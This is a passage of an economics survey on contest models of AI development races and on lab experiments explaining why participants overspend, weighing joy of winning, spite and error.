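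The two models differ on the effect of adding competitors because danger depends on different things in each. The factor (*n* − 1)/*n*² in Polborn's condition also sets each player's equilibrium spending in a lottery contest, where individual spending falls as players join but total spending rises. In Polborn's 2025 model, danger depends on a single player's choice, the highest *x*, so it falls along with individual effort. In the 2026 model, total effort on speed rises with the number of firms, at the expense of safety.

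Gan shows how much such assumptions matter by comparing two versions of a model in which AI companies decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. In the first version, adding a company doesn't change the industry's total danger if the share of computing power devoted to research stays the same, so each company causes a smaller part of that danger. Companies then race harder as their number grows. They devote 11% of their computing power to research when there are two companies, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. In the second version, each company adds its own fixed amount of danger. The incentive from the prize is strongest with three companies and weakens beyond that, so each company may slow down as more enter. Total danger still rises with each added company in every case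 Gan calculated, up to five companies, because there are more sources of danger.

Which assumption fits AI better depends on the kind of catastrophe. Polborn's threshold is the same for everyone, as it was for the atomic bomb. If one bomb does not ignite the atmosphere, a second of the same design will not either. Some AI dangers may be like this, if either all systems of a certain capability are controllable or none are. But if one company's faulty training run or poor security could also cause a catastrophe, each additional company adds to the risk, and two rivals would no longer be the obvious worst case.

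### Releasing too early or too late

Other models deal with when developers release a system. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and the leader gets its full value *V*, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a loss *D*. In this winner-takes-all version, the leader can expect

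*q* · *V* − (1 − *q*) · *D* − *I*

and the follower can expect −(1 − *q*) · *D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *q* · *V* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

With *q* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, a player prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* to 200 raises the top of the range to 62.5, but players still start to deploy at 12.5.

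The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a player who waits will face an equally risky deployment by its rival. Tan's comparison leaves out the case where both wait and continue safety research, which in the same model makes a later deployment safer. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not started to race, and that in a race already under way each player must expect the other to keep racing.

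Rationality alone does not imply that firms will race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and that see each other's progress. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level cannot sustain joint restraint in equilibrium. At intermediate levels of hazard, *pacing*, in which a leader that gets too far ahead of safety pauses, is also an equilibrium, so one pair of firms could race while another, equally rational, paces. If the hazard is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at full speed is not. Greater danger can therefore restrain firms in this model, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster.

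Tan also considers players who each believe that their own system would be safer than their rival's. Fear of catastrophe then gives each player a reason to hurry. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the value AGI must have for it to deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25 in the example with *D* = 100. But if both players race for this reason, at least one is mistaken about being safer, and rational competition alone no longer explains the race.

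Competition can even make firms release AI systems later than would be best for them jointly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a system now and testing it privately first. A firm that releases early and turns out to have a safe product keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later. This can push both firms to release too early, especially if their systems are so similar that they are probably either both safe or both unsafe. But similarity also lets a firm learn from what happens to its rival's product. If private tests reveal little, each firm may wait for the other to release first, even when they would earn more in total if both released now.

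Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long as the risk of an unsafe system rises. At still higher risk, neither firm releases at first, which is also best for their joint profits. They assume a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so their model suits serious but recoverable failures better than the irreversible catastrophe in most of the other models.

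### Equilibrium as an assumption

Gan makes the strongest numerical case that rational competition is enough to explain dangerous AI races. Gan separates two reasons companies race faster than they would under a common rule. They compete for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, with three companies, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 12% if speed no longer helps a company win the prize, and to 33% if the contest remains but each company counts all the danger from its own research. The common rule lowers it to 6%. The two causes reinforce each other, and neither requires anyone to misjudge the odds or enjoy winning.

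Gan assumed that companies behave like rational competitors and did not observe whether they do. Fitting decisiveness to an assumed speed of development requires assuming that the race is in equilibrium. The assumed speed determines only the product of decisiveness and the prize's share of the companies' total stakes. A company with a modest prize and a strong desire to win could therefore race at the same speed as one with a larger prize and no such desire, and the calibration could not distinguish them.

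The other models leave the same question open. Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn and the rest work out what players would do in equilibrium, given what they value and know, but none of them compares that equilibrium with what companies or governments actually spend or the risks they take. These models predict a fast and dangerous race under many conditions, so seeing one would not show whether developers were spending more than the equilibrium amount, which is what the experimenters mean by overspending. Finding out would require estimates of the prize and the odds, which are assumptions in these models.

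## The view that people pay extra to win and to beat rivals

Equilibrium predictions assume that people care only about expected earnings. Some economists think that participants in contest experiments also care about winning for its own sake and about doing better than their rivals. On this view, much overspending comes from these motives rather than from mistakes, so practice and careful calculation would not stop it, and the people who run AI companies would bring the same motives to a race.

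### Paying for a prize of zero

Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, tested for *joy of winning*, the value a person places on winning beyond the prize itself. Participants first played 30 rounds of a four-player lottery contest for a prize of 120, where equilibrium spending is 22.5. They then played once more for a prize of zero. Sheremeta told them that they would have to pay whatever they spent and would receive no money if they won.

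Someone who cares only about money should spend nothing on a worthless prize. More than 40% of participants spent something, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more on the prize of 120. The two amounts were loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that both amounts put the participants in exactly the same order.

Sheremeta acknowledged two other explanations in the 2013 review. Participants may have felt obliged to spend something because the experimenter had asked them to (an experimenter demand effect). Or people who make errors when the prize is 120 may also make errors when it is zero, which would produce the correlation even if nobody enjoyed winning.

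Five later papers replicated the finding, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Replication doesn't answer either objection, though, because repeating the task also repeats the pressure to take part and the opportunity for confusion. The simplicity of the zero-prize decision is a better reply to the objection about confusion. A participant may struggle to work out the best response in a four-player lottery, but it's hard to misunderstand a choice about whether to spend money on a prize worth nothing.

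Sheremeta's 2010 experiment also included an elimination contest, in which participants had to win a first stage to reach a final. They overspent in both stages. With experience, they overspent less in the first stage but not in the final. If errors caused the overspending, it should have faded with practice in both stages, though participants had less practice at finals because only first-stage winners reached them. Participants also spent more in total than those in an equivalent one-stage contest, contrary to the theory. Joy of winning could explain this too, if people enjoy winning each stage.

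Boosey and Brown, in *Contests with network-based externalities*, gave a similar test to 330 students at Florida State University. The students had already played many rounds in groups of six, with 800 tokens to spend in each round and a prize of 500. Only 22% spent anything to win a prize of zero, and half of those spent a single token.

| Spending on the prize of zero | Share of participants | Average spending on the prize of 500, first ten rounds |
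|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 175 |
| 1 | 11% | 207 |
| 2 to 15 | 3% | 241 |
| 16 to 100 | 4% | 259 |
| More than 100 | 4% | 346 |

Spending on the real prize rises at every step, as we would expect if some people enjoy winning more than others. But equilibrium spending was 69 tokens, so even the students who spent nothing on the worthless prize overspent by about 150%. If everybody had behaved like them, the average student would have overspent by about 106 tokens instead of 121. On these figures, joy of winning accounts for only about an eighth of the overspending.

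However, the zero-prize test may understate the motive. A student who expects five rivals to spend nothing has no reason to spend more than the one token that guarantees a win, no matter how much they would enjoy winning. Others may enjoy winning only when there is a real prize.

### How much joy of winning would be needed

Suppose that winning gives each player satisfaction worth *w* in money, on top of the prize *v*. In the lottery contest, a player who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* can then expect

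(*v* + *w*) · *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

This is the original payoff with *v* + *w* in place of *v*, so in equilibrium each of *n* players spends

*x* = (*n* − 1)(*v* + *w*) / *n*²

Dividing this by ordinary equilibrium spending, (*n* − 1)*v*/*n*², gives 1 + *w*/*v*. The overspending rate is therefore simply *w*/*v*.

To explain the median overspending rate of 72% in Sheremeta's review, *w* would have to be 0.72*v*. With a prize of 100, two players would each have to value winning itself at 72, and would spend 43 instead of 25. Most people dislike risk, which lowers spending in lottery contests, so if joy of winning were the only reason for overspending, *w* would have to be even higher.

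How much the joy of winning would add to AI spending depends largely on whether *w* is a fixed sum or grows with the prize. Millner and Pratt's participants overspent by 12% when competing for $8. If joy of winning caused all of the overspending, winning was worth an extra 96 cents to them. Suppose two AI companies compete for a $100 billion prize. If the person in charge of each would pay a million dollars for the satisfaction of winning, the companies would overspend by only 0.001%. But if *w* is 12% of the prize, each company would spend an extra $3 billion, and if it is 72%, an extra $18 billion.

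*Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) leaves open whether the joy of winning, *w*, depends on the size of the prize or the number of contestants. The zero-prize test can't settle this, because it can't detect joy that is a fixed percentage of the prize, which would be zero when the prize is zero. Participants who still spend must get some joy from winning that doesn't depend on the money, but if that joy is a fixed sum, it would hardly matter in a race for billions. Winning a race that makes history might be far more satisfying than winning in a laboratory, but spending on a worthless prize can't show how much more.

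Comparing contests with different prizes is more informative. In Sheremeta's 2011 experiment, participants overspent by roughly 30% both in a two-player contest for 60 and in a four-player contest for 120. A fixed *w* large enough to explain the overspending in the two-player contest would produce only half that rate in the four-player contest, because the prize was twice as large. The similar rates suggest that *w* grew with the prize. But the number of players also changed, so participants may have enjoyed winning more because they had more people to beat.

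If *w* can vary with the number of rivals, the theory can fit the results of Lim and colleagues' experiment, where the prize was always 1,000 tokens. But *w* would have to be about 320 tokens with two players, 600 with four and 2,300 with nine. Beating eight people may well feel better than beating one, but it is hard to believe that the feeling was worth more than twice the prize. If *w* can depend on both the prize and the number of players, some value of *w* will fit any amount of overspending, so the theory explains little unless someone measures *w* in another way.

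People also differ in how much they enjoy winning, and those who enjoy it more may do better financially. Suppose one player values winning at 72 on top of a prize of 100, and the other cares only about the money. If the prize is worth *A* in total to the first player and *B* to the second, the first spends *A*²*B*/(*A* + *B*)² in equilibrium, and the second spends *AB*²/(*A* + *B*)². The keener player spends about 40 and wins 63% of the time, while the other spends about 23. The keener player expects to make 23 in money, and the other expects to make 14. Over many contests, the keener player would tend to come out ahead, so the leaders of the most successful companies might be unusually keen to win.

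### Paying to hold rivals back

A second possible motive is *spite*, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to lower a rival's. In a contest, a player can lower a rival's payoff substantially while giving up little. If two players compete for 100 and one raises its spending from the equilibrium of 25 to 35, its own expected gain falls by only 1.7, while its rival's falls by 8.3. A player willing to lose one dollar to make a rival lose five would therefore spend the extra 10.

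To see how much spite adds to spending, suppose that a player subtracts a fraction *a* of its rivals' average payoff from its own. The rivals together spend *Y* and win the prize whenever this player doesn't, so the player maximises

*v* · *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x* − [*a* / (*n* − 1)] · [*v* · *Y* / (*x* + *Y*) − *Y*]

The rivals' chance of winning, *Y*/(*x* + *Y*), is 1 minus the player's own chance. The player takes *Y* as given, so any term that contains only *v* and *Y* has no effect on its choice. What remains is

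*v* · [1 + *a* / (*n* − 1)] · *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

The player behaves as if the prize were larger by a factor of 1 + *a*/(*n* − 1). If all players are alike, each spends more than the standard equilibrium amount by the same factor, and the overspending rate is

*a* / (*n* − 1)

With *a* = 0.5, two players overspend by 50%, four by 17% and nine by 6%. The percentage falls as the group grows because harm to rivals is spread over more people, so their average payoff changes less. Spite would therefore matter most in a race between two serious contestants, such as two countries. Unlike a fixed joy of winning, spite would raise spending by the same percentage for a ten-dollar prize as for a ten-billion-dollar one, provided that *a* stayed the same, because the formula does not include the value of the prize.

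The experiments show the opposite, with overspending rates usually rising as the number of players increases. To reproduce Lim and colleagues' results, *a* would have to be 0.32 with two players, 1.8 with four and about 18 with nine. In groups of nine, participants would have to be willing to give up about $18 to lower their rivals' average payoff by $1.

The formula fits somewhat better if players resent their rivals' total payoff instead of the average. The division by *n* − 1 then disappears, so the overspending rate is *a* for any number of players. But to fit the data, *a* would still have to rise from 0.32 with two players to 2.3 with nine. Spite may well explain some overspending in small groups, but neither version explains why the rate rises with the number of players. One alternative explanation is that players make mistakes.

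### Evidence that people care about relative payoffs

According to Sheremeta's review, Benedikt Herrmann and Henrik Orzen looked more directly at participants' attitudes to other people's earnings, and found in 2008 that these attitudes were related to how much participants spent in contests. They interpreted the motive as a dislike of earning less than others, which is milder than wanting others to do badly.

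The distinction affects how much overspending to expect. Suppose each of two players subtracts from its payoff a fraction *b* of any amount by which it falls behind the other, but doesn't care how far ahead it is. Spending more makes a player less likely to lose, but leaves it further behind if it loses anyway. The same steps as before give an overspending rate of *b*/(2 + *b*). At *b* = 0.5 this is 20%, compared with 50% for two spiteful players with *a* = 0.5.

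In 2012, Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues used a set of either-or choices to measure people's attitudes separately from their behaviour in contests. People whose choices showed spite or a dislike of inequality put significantly more effort into contests with real tasks. This is better evidence than contest spending alone, because the experimenters didn't infer the motive from the behaviour they were trying to explain.

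*Facing Your Opponents* (Mago, Samak and Sheremeta, 2016) combines joy of winning and concern for relative payoffs in a single model. In the experiment, 51% of participants showed positive joy of winning and 67% behaved as if they sought higher status, meaning a higher payoff than the rest of the group, so at least 18% must have done both. A person can also have a negative *a*, which means they want others to do well. Two players with *a* = −0.5 would spend only 12.5 each on a prize of 100, so generous people can partly offset the effect of spiteful ones on average spending.

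Mago and colleagues also showed some participants photographs of their opponents. Those participants spent less, though still significantly more than the equilibrium amount. A photograph doesn't help anyone calculate odds, so the drop suggests that feelings about rivals affect spending. The experimenters attribute the drop to reduced social distance, which they say made people more cooperative.

Telling participants how much others had spent didn't change total spending, but it made their choices more alike. This is a little surprising if two-thirds of the participants were trying to outdo one another, since the information would have helped them do so.

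### Why spite might survive

An evolutionary argument offers a reason to expect spite in contests. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, asked which level of spending would last if successful behaviour spread through a small group, whether through imitation of the most successful players, learning from experience or transmission from parents to children. A level of spending is *evolutionarily stable* if no single player who departs from it ends up with more than the players who stick to it. Equilibrium spending instead requires that no single player who departs from it ends up with more than that player had before.

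In a lottery contest among *n* players for a prize *v*, every dollar spent has the same expected return, *v* divided by total spending. When total spending is below the prize, each dollar returns more than a dollar on average, so whoever spends the most earns the most. If the others copy the biggest spender, total spending rises until it equals the prize and each player spends *v*/*n*.

Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and each spends 25. If one raises its spending to 50, its expected gain falls from 25 to 16.7, but its rival's falls to 8.3. The bigger spender now expects to gain less than before but more than its rival, so its behaviour spreads. Once both spend 50, each expects to gain nothing. If one then cuts back to 40, it expects to gain 4.4, but the rival still spending 50 expects to gain 5.6, so lower spending doesn't spread.

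These players behave as if they subtracted their rivals' average payoff from their own, which is the spite formula with *a* = 1. The overspending rate is 1/(*n* − 1), or 100% for two players, 33% for four and 12.5% for nine. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, explains that total spending equals the prize whatever the number of players. Total spending can exceed the prize in contests slightly more decisive than a lottery. With two players and *r* = 1.5, for example, each would spend 75 on a prize of 100.

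Total spending by Lim and colleagues' participants rose steeply with group size, whereas the evolutionary argument implies that it would always equal the prize. This argument for spite is also limited to small groups, because in a very large population evolutionarily stable behaviour has to be an ordinary equilibrium.

Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton's experiment fits the argument better. Information about rivals' choices and earnings raised spending in their share contest, where total spending had been below the prize, so the biggest spenders earned the most. The same information lowered spending in the lottery contest, where total spending usually exceeded the prize and the smallest spenders earned the most on average. Copying the best earners would have moved spending in the same directions. Joy of winning is unlikely to explain the increase in the share contest, because no one wins a share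 contest outright.

The evolutionary argument does not show that spite in particular evolved. A strong joy of winning also makes people spend more than their rivals, so it could spread in the same way.

Leininger also shows that the same behaviour can occur without spite. Suppose the losers pay for the winner's prize in equal shares, as when a political decision transfers income from some groups to another. With two players and a prize of 100, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100, so the difference between winning and losing is 200. Players who care only about their own money then spend 50 each, the same amount as in the evolutionary argument. With *n* players and a prize of *v*, the difference is *n* · *v*/(*n* − 1).

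An AI company that would lose existing customers if a rival won is in a similar position. An observer who counted only what the company would gain by winning, and ignored what it would lose if beaten, might wrongly attribute its high spending to spite.

### When the prize also helps or harms the losers

Boosey and Brown's main experiment varied what happened to the losers. In one version, all six players in a group were connected to each other. The winner received 500 tokens, and depending on the condition, each loser lost 400 tokens, was unaffected or gained 400. Equilibrium spending depends on the difference between winning and losing, which was therefore 900, 500 or 100 tokens.

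| Effect of a win on each loser | Difference between winning and losing | Equilibrium spending | Actual spending | Excess | Overspending rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 400 | 900 | 125 | 180 | 55 | 44% |
| None | 500 | 69 | 123 | 54 | 78% |
| Gains 400 | 100 | 14 | 54 | 40 | 288% |

Students spent more when the stakes were higher, as the theory predicts, but they always spent above the equilibrium amount. The excess was roughly constant in tokens, so it was much larger as a percentage when little was at stake.

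A fixed joy of winning would raise spending by the same number of tokens in each condition. An excess of 54 tokens requires a *w* of about 390 tokens, or just under a dollar at the experiment's exchange rate. Spite would instead raise spending by the same percentage in each condition, because the harm that a win does to rivals shrinks in proportion to the player's own stake. Even with *a* = 1, six players who resented their rivals' average payoff would overspend by only 20%, which is 25, 14 and 3 tokens in the three conditions. The results therefore fit joy of winning better than spite as the main motive. They also fit error, because nobody can spend less than zero, so mistakes mostly push the average up when equilibrium spending is only 14 tokens.

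The roughly constant excess is consistent with students' joy of winning being either a fixed sum or proportional to the prize they received. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the winner received 500 tokens in every condition, and only the losers' payoffs changed.

Boosey and Brown's own analysis suggests that people care less about winning when the losers benefit. They looked at groups in which every player had the same number of connections. When a win had no effect on the losers, students spent 0.68 tokens more for each extra token they later spent on the worthless prize. The figure was about the same when a win harmed the losers, but fell to 0.48 when it helped them.

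In other groups, some players had more connections than others, and neither joy of winning nor spite explains their behaviour well. In the star network, one central player was connected to five outer players, who were connected only to the centre. When a win harmed the players connected to the winner, a win by the centre hurt five people and a win by an outer player hurt one. Outer players overspent by 141% in this condition, while the centre's spending was not significantly above equilibrium. Boosey and Brown suggest that the outer players were trying to stop the centre from winning because that would harm the group most.

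When a win helped connected players instead, outer players overspent by only 58%. The centre player should then have spent nothing and hoped for a rival to win, but in five of the 18 groups the centre player kept spending substantial amounts. The outer players in those groups held back on average, which made a win by the centre, the outcome that would benefit the most people, more likely. Concern for others is a plausible explanation, although Boosey and Brown did not design the experiment to test for it and behaviour varied a lot between groups. An AI developer might have a similar motive. If its leaders believed that a rival would use powerful AI dangerously, they might overspend to protect other people, whether or not they were right about the rival.

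### Telling the motives apart

When players have both joy of winning and spite towards their rivals' average payoff, the two effects add up. The overspending rate is

*w* / *v* + *a* / (*n* − 1)

One average is not enough to estimate both *w* and *a*. Two players who overspend by 72% might have no spite and value winning at 72% of the prize, or have *a* = 0.5 and value winning at 22% of the prize. Experimenters could separate *w* from *a* by changing the prize and the number of players independently, but only if they knew how *w* changes with each.

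It is even harder to distinguish enjoying a win from hating a loss. If losing hurts a player by an amount *l*, and the player wins with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

*p* · *v* − (1 − *p*) · *l* − *x* = *p* · (*v* + *l*) − *l* − *x*

Because the *l* subtracted at the end is the same however much the player spends, the player spends exactly as much as someone for whom the joy of winning is worth *l*. A 2008 study by Delgado and colleagues found evidence for this dislike of losing in a different kind of auction, where only the winner pays. When Sheremeta wrote the 2013 review, nobody had tested for it in contests.

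Enjoying winning and hating losing can lead to the same spending but have different effects on whether people want to compete. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and spend 43 each. If they spend this much because winning itself is worth an extra 72 to each of them, each expects a payoff of 43, including the enjoyment, and is glad to take part. If they do so because losing feels as bad to each of them as giving up 72, each expects a payoff of −29 and would prefer that there were no contest. Leaders of AI companies who dread being beaten might therefore race just as hard as those who love to win, yet be much more willing to call the race off.

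The experiments give good reason to think that some people enjoy winning and some care about doing better than others, but it is much less clear that these motives cause most of the overspending. When all of Boosey and Brown's players were connected and a win did not affect the losers, students spent an average of 190 tokens in the first ten rounds but only 123 in later rounds with the same stakes. More than half of the overspending disappeared with experience. The thrill of winning may have worn off, but it is at least as likely that the students learned to make fewer mistakes.

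## The view that overspending is mostly error

A simpler explanation for overspending is that people misjudge contests because they are hard. Few participants can work out equilibrium spending in their heads, and in most experiments a random mistake is more likely to push spending up than down. If error is the main cause, overspending should shrink when experimenters explain the contest better or give more useful feedback, even though neither changes how much participants enjoy winning.

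### Random mistakes and the size of the budget

Economists usually model such mistakes with *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. Players choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, and they expect others to do the same. In the most common version, the probability that a player spends *x* is proportional to

exp(*E*(*x*) / *m*)

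Here *E*(*x*) is the expected payoff from spending *x*, given how the others play, and *m* measures error. If one option pays 10 more than another and *m* is 10, the player chooses it about 2.7 times as often. As *m* approaches zero, players almost always choose the best option, which gives the ordinary equilibrium. As *m* grows, their choices approach random guessing, where every amount from zero to the whole budget is equally likely, so average spending approaches half the budget.

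The budget therefore affects spending even when it is larger than anyone should want to spend. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 with four players competing for a prize of 120, where equilibrium spending is 22.5 per player. Some participants had a budget of 60 and others had 40. Random guesses would average 30 and 20 respectively, so mistakes should push spending above 22.5 with the larger budget and below it with the smaller one. Participants spent 29.3 on average with the larger budget and 21.0 with the smaller one.

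The result fits the model well, but the evidence is limited. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* lists only 12 participants with the budget of 40 and 48 with the budget of 60 (and gives slightly different averages, of 21.6 and 30.0). Sheremeta points out that people with a larger budget may spend more because they are richer. The budget of 40 also prevents anyone who loves winning enough to spend 50 from doing so.

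The participants were not simply guessing either, although both averages are close to what guesswork would produce. In the same study's two-player contest, where guesswork would again average 30, participants spent only 19.7. Mistakes lost players more points in that contest. Given what others were spending, a player who spent the whole budget there earned about 26 points less than the best choice would have, compared with 14 in the four-player contest. Quantal response equilibrium predicts this pattern, with choices closer to guesswork where mistakes lose fewer points.

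Error, unlike spite, can also explain why overspending rates rise with the number of players. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, a player choosing at random would spend 600 tokens on average, whatever the group size, while equilibrium spending per player falls from 250 tokens with two players to 99 with nine. Mistakes therefore pull spending further above equilibrium in larger groups. Lim and colleagues used the model to predict this increase before comparing the prediction with their results.

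The model can even account for some underspending. In a 2004 experiment by Robert Shupp, four players with budgets of 40 competed for a prize of 144. Equilibrium spending was 27, random guesses would have averaged 20, and participants spent about 19. The model does less well with Shogren and Baik's experiment, where random guesses would have averaged 12 but participants spent almost exactly the equilibrium amount of 8. Their small budget limited how much they could overspend, but it doesn't explain why they didn't overspend at all.

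### Why mistakes are cheap and hard to notice

Overspending costs a player little. In a four-player contest for a prize worth *v*, each player spends 0.1875*v* in equilibrium and has an expected gain of 0.0625*v*. If one player doubles their spending while the others keep theirs the same, that player's chance of winning rises from 25% to 40%, and their expected gain falls to 0.025*v*, which is 40% of the equilibrium gain (Sheremeta's review gives almost 50%). With a prize of 120 and a budget of 60, the player would finish the round with 63 on average instead of 67.5.

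Smaller mistakes lose much less, and overspending by 30% gives up only 6% of the gain. Overspending also loses slightly less than underspending by the same proportion. Spending 50% too much gives up 17% of the gain, compared with 21% for spending 50% too little. But these small losses also make it cheap for people who enjoy winning to overspend on purpose, so they don't prove that overspending is a mistake.

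In a typical contest, doubling equilibrium spending lowers a participant's expected earnings, including the budget, by only 7%. People are bad at noticing differences this small. *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information* (Masiliūnas, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between two options, one of which paid 9% more on average. They chose the better option only about half the time, even after 200 tries. Contest participants also have many more than two amounts to choose from.

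Luck makes learning harder still. Suppose a rival always spends 25 on a prize of 100. A player who spends 25 has an expected gain of 25, and one who spends 50 has an expected gain of 16.7. But in any one round the player wins either 100 or nothing, so a difference of 8.3 is hard to detect. A player who learned only from results would have to try each amount about 270 times to be reasonably sure which was better. Masiliūnas notes that no contest experiment had run for more than 60 rounds.

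### What wrong beliefs about rivals can explain

Participants might calculate correctly but misjudge what their rivals will spend. If the others together spend *Y*, a player who cares only about expected money does best by spending

√(*v* · *Y*) − *Y*

The best reply is highest when *Y* is a quarter of the prize, and it is then also a quarter of the prize. With two players, that is equilibrium spending, so no belief about a single rival can justify overspending, even if the player is unsure what the rival will do.

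Sheremeta makes this argument about contests in general, but it holds fully only for two players. With more players, equilibrium spending is less than a quarter of the prize, which leaves room for wrong beliefs to raise spending. The highest overspending rate that any belief can justify is

(*n* − 2)² / [4(*n* − 1)]

This is 12.5% with three players, 33% with four and 153% with nine. A player in a large group who wrongly expects the others to spend almost nothing has good reason to spend more than the equilibrium amount.

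Even so, wrong beliefs cannot explain Lim and colleagues' results. The prize was 1,000 tokens, so no belief could justify spending more than 250, whatever the size of the group. Average spending was about 300 or more in all three group sizes. In Sheremeta's 2011 experiment, average spending was 29.3, just below the equivalent limit of 30. That amount would have made sense only if participants expected each rival to spend between about 7 and 13, but rivals were also spending about 29.

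Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, asked 188 students at Appalachian State University how much they expected their rival to spend in a two-player contest. Each student had ten tokens, the prize was eight, and equilibrium spending was two. On average, students expected their rival to spend 3.87 and spent 4.01 themselves. They were right about their rivals, but the most profitable reply to 3.87 is only about 1.7. They either could not work out that reply or wanted something besides money.

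Other experimenters removed the need to guess what an opponent would spend. Miguel Fonseca let one player see the other's spending before choosing, and the second player still spent more than the equilibrium amount. In a 2014 experiment, Masiliūnas and colleagues told participants in advance what a computer opponent would spend, which reduced overspending but did not eliminate it. Bruner and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment in which Caleb Cox found similar average spending against computers and people. That is evidence against spite, since few people would pay to make a computer worse off, but it doesn't rule out joy of winning.

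### Explaining the contest as a raffle

Experimenters usually explain a lottery contest with a formula for the chance of winning and announce the winner on a screen. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, compared this with a raffle in which every penny bought a numbered ticket, the computer drew one number, and participants saw whose ticket it was. The odds and the money were the same in both versions.

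The experiment involved 192 students, half at the University of East Anglia in Britain and half at Purdue University in the United States. Groups of four competed for 160 pence in each of 30 rounds, with equilibrium spending of 30 pence per person. Participants spent an average of 51.7 pence in the usual version, 72% above equilibrium, and 40.7 pence in the raffle, 36% above. Results were similar at the two universities, although Purdue is known for engineering and East Anglia for subjects such as creative writing.

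This is strong evidence for error because the raffle still had one winner and three losers, so anyone who enjoyed winning or disliked their rivals had the same reason to spend as before. The word "raffle" might make a contest feel less like a fight, but the instructions for both versions described the contest as bidding for a reward. The clearer explanation removed half of the overspending. The other half could come from remaining confusion or other motives. Average spending in both versions was above 40, the most that any belief about rivals could justify.

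### Shared prizes and forgone payoffs

Experimenters can also remove luck by using a share contest, which has the same equilibrium spending as the lottery contest. *Overbidding and Overspreading in Rent-Seeking Experiments* (Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, 2014) found that sharing the prize brought average spending closer to equilibrium.

The improvement depended on how much mistakes cost. In half of the contests run by Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, each unit of spending cost the same. In the other half, each additional unit cost more than the last, which made overspending more expensive. They report that sharing the prize made a significant difference only when the unit cost rose. Removing luck may not help much if participants still lose little by making mistakes.

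Supporters of the joy-of-winning explanation reasonably reply that sharing the prize removes the thrill of winning along with the luck, so participants may have spent less because they understood the contest better or because they found it less exciting. Sheremeta accepts this point in the 2013 review.

Masiliūnas separated the two explanations by also varying what participants learned after each round. In some contests, they saw their *forgone payoffs*, which are what they would have earned from every other amount they could have spent. In an online experiment with 142 students in Singapore, pairs competed for 80 points, and equilibrium spending was 20. Some students saw their forgone payoffs in rounds 11 to 30, and others never did. The table shows average spending in the last ten of the 40 rounds, when nobody saw forgone payoffs.

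| Earlier feedback | One player wins the prize | Players share the prize |
|---|---|---|
| No forgone payoffs | 28.9 (45% above equilibrium) | 27.4 (37% above equilibrium) |
| Forgone payoffs in rounds 11 to 30 | 40.1 (101% above equilibrium) | 19.9 (at equilibrium) |

Students who shared the prize had no chance of the thrill of winning, but without information about their forgone payoffs, they overspent almost as much as those who competed for the whole prize. Those who shared the prize and had seen their forgone payoffs stopped overspending on average. The information gave students no reason to like their rivals more, so spite is also an unlikely explanation for the original overspending.

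In the lottery contest, the same information did not reduce spending. Average spending was higher with it, though not significantly. This is probably because students saw what each amount would have earned with that round's draw, so a student who had just lost could often see that spending more would have won the prize.

Masiliūnas tested the thrill of winning in another way, in a laboratory experiment with 144 participants in the Netherlands. Pairs competed for a prize of eight points with a budget of eight, and equilibrium spending was two. In a *reverse contest*, spending bought a guaranteed share of the prize, while unspent money bought a chance of winning a second prize. People who enjoy winning should spend less than two in this version, to improve their chance at the second prize.

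They spent 2.60 instead, even after 20 rounds with information on forgone payoffs. By then, participants in the ordinary lottery contest were spending 3.28, and those who shared the prize without a lottery were spending 1.99. Slow learning explains overspending in the reverse contest much better than joy of winning does. But joy of winning may explain part of the gap between 2.60 and 3.28. Masiliūnas found that a model combining the two fitted the data best, with learning explaining more than joy of winning.

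Participants learned little from the ordinary lottery contest, as their choices and advice showed. In the last ten rounds, 72% of their choices were above two, which is never the best reply, whatever the rival does. Only 3% of choices were that high when the prize was shared. When Masiliūnas asked participants what they would tell a friend to spend, 81% of those who had shared the prize recommended the equilibrium amount, compared with 8% in the lottery contest.

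### Haste and incomplete reasoning

Some people may overspend because they act on their first thought. In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, Sheremeta (2016) used the same participants to test the main explanations for overspending, and measured impulsiveness with the cognitive reflection test, which asks questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

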